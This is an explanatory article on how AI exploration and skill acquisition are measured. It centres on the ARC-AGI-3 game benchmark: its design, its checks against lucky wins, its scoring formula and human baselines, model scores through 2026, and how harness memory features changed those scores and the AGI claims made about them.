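When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed to new forecasts in August 2018, forecasters' last estimate was June 2019. That was reasonable for a specialized program, since *Go-Explore* appeared in January 2019. The forecast date for a general system that can also play the game was once 2025 and is now 2027 or 2028.

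The weakly-general question was still open on Metaculus in July 2026, so no demonstration or developer statement had resolved it. Individuals have tried general models on other games. One blogger tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on video games partly because of this question.

A run from September 2026 gives a better idea of what a current model can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. The software around the model paused the game while the model chose its next moves, then carried them out. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two without the pauses. The run took 3,336 tool calls, roughly one for every two seconds of play, and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's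 normal prices.

Two hours is 2 percent of the Metaculus budget, and even 24 hours is well within it. Cost would be a tighter limit than the number of frames, since 100 hours of unpaused play at the same rate would cost about $29,000. But the same arrangement might not satisfy the Atari condition, because Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots, which is more than "just visual inputs". Pausing also removes the need for quick reactions, and much of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge for a person is jumping over a skull at the right moment. CozyBlaze said that the run still had many problems and should not be treated as a benchmark.

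Portal and Montezuma's Revenge are both famous games, and players have published maps and walkthroughs that a model trained on the internet has probably read. The Metaculus conditions limit the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of guides to Montezuma's Revenge. A model that knows the map is like the agent that knows the lock's code. It could visit all 24 rooms in an afternoon, and nobody could tell from the room count how well it would explore a game no one had written about.

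## ARC-AGI-3: reaching unstated goals in unfamiliar games

A fair test of exploration needs games that no system has seen or read about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, set up a studio to make them. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and has 135 games, 110 of them private. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

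### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The benchmark is based on Chollet's argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of its skill at any particular task. Skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can program it in or train the system on enormous amounts of similar data. On the combination lock, for example, the 49-entry table beats the learner on its own lock, but only the learner acquires a skill during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

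Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows pairs of small colored grids. The test taker infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help, but shortcuts are still possible. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation suspects that newer language models were trained on huge numbers of similar tasks. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

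A puzzle of this kind gives the test taker all the information at the start, whereas a game player has to act to get it.

### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, so there are $16^{4096}$ possible grids, or about $10^{4932}$. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. Nothing moves while the player is thinking.

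A game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player reaches a winning state. The goal is therefore a set of states, as in the other tests, but the player isn't told which states. A language model receives only the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the lock example, the player would face four buttons and a display with no hint that anything should open. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a player must be able to explore, build a model of the rules, set goals, and plan how to reach them.

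The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things act on purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and green doesn't mean "go". The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

These rules make it possible to guess a goal before reaching it. They also limit the goals to ones a human designer would think of. A system that explored just as well but did not treat a completed pattern as a likely goal would do worse. That is reasonable in a comparison with people, but it makes the test less neutral than one that draws its goals from all the states of an environment.

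### Guards against cheap passes

Before accepting a game, the studio checks whether a player could win it by luck. One program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps. Another plays at random for 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level after the tutorial. The six-press lock would fail this second test, because it would open about 183 times in a run that long. A ten-press code would take about 1.4 million random presses on average, so that lock would stay closed for the whole run about half the time. Passing shows that lucky wins are rare, but a game that random play wins about once every million steps could easily pass.

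The studio also uses a program to map the reachable states of each level, by the same method used for the lock in the first section, except that the program stops at a fixed limit if a level is too large. It then estimates from the map how often random play would win.

An incomplete map can still put an upper limit on how often random play wins, because random play must reach the unmapped part before it can win there. Suppose a map of the lock covers only states 0 to 3. Six random presses get beyond state 3 about 1 percent of the time, so they can't open the lock more often than that. They actually open it 0.02 percent of the time. The studio allows at most one random win in 10,000 attempts. The paper illustrates the method with the first level of a game called ls20, which random play wins once in 355 attempts. The designers tolerate lucky wins on tutorials, which count least toward the score.

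Both checks concern blind search, and a slightly smarter search can do much better. If a player must click three particular cells in order, a program that clicks anywhere needs about 69 billion attempts on average, but one that clicks only on visible objects needs at most 1,000 if there are ten of them. The top two entries in a 2025 preview competition used this kind of informed search. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games, while the leading language models scored below 1 percent on the full benchmark at its release. The two sets of games differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a program built for these games clearly had an early advantage.

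The scoring counts every action to guard against informed search. Novel games guard against practice, and the studio tests their novelty by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50 percent shorter than their separate solutions joined together.

Taken literally, this test detects only near-duplicates. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, a program that solves both games must be at least as long as the longer one, so it can be 50 percent shorter than the two together only if both have the same length and one program of that length solves both games. The result also depends on which solutions the developers compare. Suppose two locks have different six-press codes. The shortest solutions just press the stored codes, and no program of the same length opens both locks, so the test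 would classify them as distinct. If the developers had instead written a program that learns the code as the solution to each lock, the test would classify the locks as duplicates.

### A score worked by hand

For a given level, let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ the number the system took. The level's score is

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right),$$

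and an unfinished level scores 0. Squaring makes waste expensive, because a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If a system completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, the game's score is

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1 + 2\cdot S_2 + \dots + k\cdot S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right).$$

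The first term prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
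| 4 | 24 | 40 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights sum to 21, so the score is 5.49/21, or 26.1 percent. Completing four levels limits it to 10/21, or 47.6 percent, which makes no difference here. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a level to score 132 percent and raise the result to 27.8. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent.)

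Testers stop the system on level 5 because it has used five times the human number of actions. The paper calls the effect of this limit negligible because a level finished that slowly would score at most 4 percent, but stopping the system also prevents it from scoring on later levels. A system that needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 and matches people on every other level would score 91 percent if allowed to continue, but only 5 percent if stopped on level 2.

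The formula doesn't distinguish learning from supplied knowledge. If the learner's 37.5 presses were the baseline for the lock, the agent that already knows the code would earn the maximum. The foundation demonstrated this problem by releasing a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Official scores therefore come from 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test companies' models over the internet. Another 55 games are fully private and are used for a prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different rules.

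### Which people set the baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the studio accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the upper median number of actions among the people who finished it, which is the third-lowest number if five people finished.

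The slogan "Humans score 100%", which ARC Prize (2026) used at the launch, thus means that every game was solved by someone, not that a typical person would score 100 percent. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed it, and the baseline for each level excludes anyone who failed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring method makes a low figure likely, because slow levels reduce a score much more than fast levels can raise it.

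### From half a percent to 99.9

The launch announcement reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI. The paper's April version raised the reported best score at release to 0.50 percent. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
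| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored below half a percent. The models often noticed what a button did without working out why it mattered. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that one button turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong theory that happened to work, then failed the second because it kept applying that theory.

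Astra was far better at this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that AI systems able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people.

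A November result shows the same pattern. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a harness whose agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically with 23 percent fewer actions than people. It scored only 59.4 percent because it got no credit for the levels it didn't finish.

The action count also leaves out thinking. A player can try a thousand moves in its head, or in a program it has written, and only the moves it makes in the game count. This doesn't help with a lock whose code is unknown, but it helps a great deal once the player knows the rules. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid about $18 per person for each game solved, including a share of the participation fee and the bonus.

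### What each harness remembers

The two Astra scores differ because the model had different information available from earlier turns. The Standard harness sends it the earlier grids and its visible replies, but discards the private reasoning before each reply. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history holds at most 42 grids, while the sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions. A model can keep a rule it has discovered by writing it in a reply, but it must copy the rule into later replies before the harness drops the earlier one.

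The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and replaces a long history with a summary (compaction). Neither feature contains advice about the games.

OpenAI had tested these two features in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with both features on, and it produced a sixth as much text with them on. OpenAI's explanation is that the model no longer had to work out the game afresh before every move. If so, some of the failures that ARC Prize found in earlier models may also have been failures of memory, since a model that can't see why it rejected Tetris ten moves ago may well consider it again.

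Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affects performance a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Adapter. Surprisingly, models using the Standard harness do better with private reasoning switched off than with a little of it, possibly because they then do more of their thinking in their visible replies, which the harness keeps.

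OpenAI changed two things at once, so its experiment can't separate their effects. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) changed one thing at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

| What the harness does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites the model to take notes (close to Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarizes old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
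| Summarizes old turns, doesn't invite notes | 36.3 |
| Summarizes old turns and keeps private reasoning, doesn't invite notes (Adapter) | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together recovered 86 percent of the gap without access to private reasoning. If this holds more widely, most of the Adapter's advantage doesn't depend on anything specific to one company. But the evidence is thin, because each score rests on one run per game, and two runs of the same game with the first harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games with a large gap between the two official harnesses, so the results don't apply to games where the Adapter helps little.

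In a separate experiment by the same author, forgetting a fact hurt performance only when the model couldn't recover it. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, had to choose among ten options using a fact from earlier in the task. When the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, it was always right. When it couldn't look it up, it was right 7.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A rule worked out on an early level of ARC-AGI-3 falls somewhere between these cases, because the model can rediscover it only by taking more actions.

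### Does the score belong to the model?

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper originally promised official scores without a harness, on the grounds that an AGI wouldn't need special help with a new task. But a model needs software to send it the grids and carry out its moves, and the simple software that did this was already a harness. ARC Prize now calls it one and publishes scores for both versions.

The paper's objections apply mainly to harnesses built for these games. In its own tests, researchers developed harnesses using three public games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, so the score partly measured its designers' ingenuity. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies. The paper also predicted that the most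 general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products, as these two features have.

The comparison with people also favors the Adapter, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They had no notepad and couldn't run code, so a harness that provides both is less like the human test. One such harness, *PRO-LONG* (2026), records every observation and action in a log that the model can search with programs it writes. When ARC Prize tried Astra with it, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for tracking patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

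Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a bolder claim for a harness. Strands is an open-source kit for building AI agents, and its makers adapted PRO-LONG's method to it. They report that Claude Opus 5 completed every level. They contrast this with the model's official score of 30.16 percent to show how much intelligence "gets left on the table without a harness".

The two figures almost certainly come from different games. The post mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026) notes that the foundation doesn't release the other two sets for general academic use. Opus 5's 30.16 percent is for semi-private games, which are harder. ARC Prize never publishes official scores for the public games, because it can't rule out that developers designed a system with those games in mind. The Strands result shows that Opus 5 can finish the public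 games with files, search tools and code, but because the games differ, it doesn't show how many of the 70 points came from the harness.

A good harness can't replace a good model, though. By Lencevicius's count, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished only nine of the 25 public games in ARC Prize's published runs with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored nearly 100 percent on harder games with the same kind of harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which must be due to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9, which changes both the model and the harness.

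The Adapter score is the better guide to what a product can do, because developers can use the same features. The Standard score measures how well a model manages its own notes under conditions it wasn't trained for. That is a real ability, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would be considered severely impaired, and might well score below 62.7 percent.

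### Saturation and AGI

OpenAI's launch post in September said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The company also presented the model as the probable start of AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026).

The first claim is sound for Astra with the Provider Adapter. By the paper's definition, a system beats the benchmark when it matches human action efficiency on private games it hasn't seen before. Astra exceeded the baseline on nearly every level and scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI could also cite Chollet to support calling this an important step. When the benchmark was new, he said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will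 warn when AGI arrives*.

ARC Prize agrees that Astra is a major advance but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules, definite endings and a narrow format, unlike most of the real world. TNW quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

A critic might object that the foundation moves the goal whenever a system reaches it. The foundation does this openly. The paper describes the benchmark series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap a moving target. On this view, a system that fails the games isn't yet an AGI, but passing them shows only that testers need a harder test. The harness results also weaken the claim that failing rules out AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent looked like evidence of a deep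 inability to learn, but two changes to its memory nearly tripled its score on the public games.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of paid work, so a score on these games does not show whether Astra meets that definition. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

### Grids as a domain

Counting actions against a human baseline avoids units that make sense in only one game, such as rooms visited, so the same formula works for a maze and a painting puzzle. But people have to play first, so the formula can't score a task that nobody has done. It also gives every action equal weight, which works when an action is a key press but less well if one action sends an email and another shuts down a power station.

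Although their rules differ, the games also share the same grid, colors and controls, and nothing in them changes unless the player acts. A developer could generate millions of such games and train a system on them, much as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and says official scores should discount it as far as possible. Keeping the test games private stops a system from memorizing them, but not from practicing on similar ones. ARC Prize doesn't say in its analysis whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. A narrow system that could learn any new grid game quickly but do nothing else could still get a perfect score.

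Astra isn't narrow in that extreme sense, but its other results didn't match the jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at the launch. (The firm replaced that version of the index the next day.) Astra made up answers less often than its predecessor and did better on long pieces of office work, but did worse on banking support and scientific programming.

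A better model has nothing left to gain on ARC-AGI-3, but later models still had room to improve at office work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the company's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on a new version of GDPval. On questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it was right on all five attempts only 62.5 percent of the time. An office worker who could learn any of the grid games in a few minutes would probably also make mistakes with spreadsheets.

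The games also leave out most of what happens after someone acquires a skill. A player has to carry lessons from one level to the next, but each game starts from nothing, and the score doesn't reward remembering the previous one. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this kind of memory with a long stream of tasks, including some from ARC-AGI-1, and measures how much less a system spends as it gains experience. It tested GPT-6 Luna with three commercially or publicly available harnesses that keep information between tasks. None of them, as shipped, produced a measurable saving at any level of reasoning effort. Astra might do better because it is a much larger model than Luna, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this.
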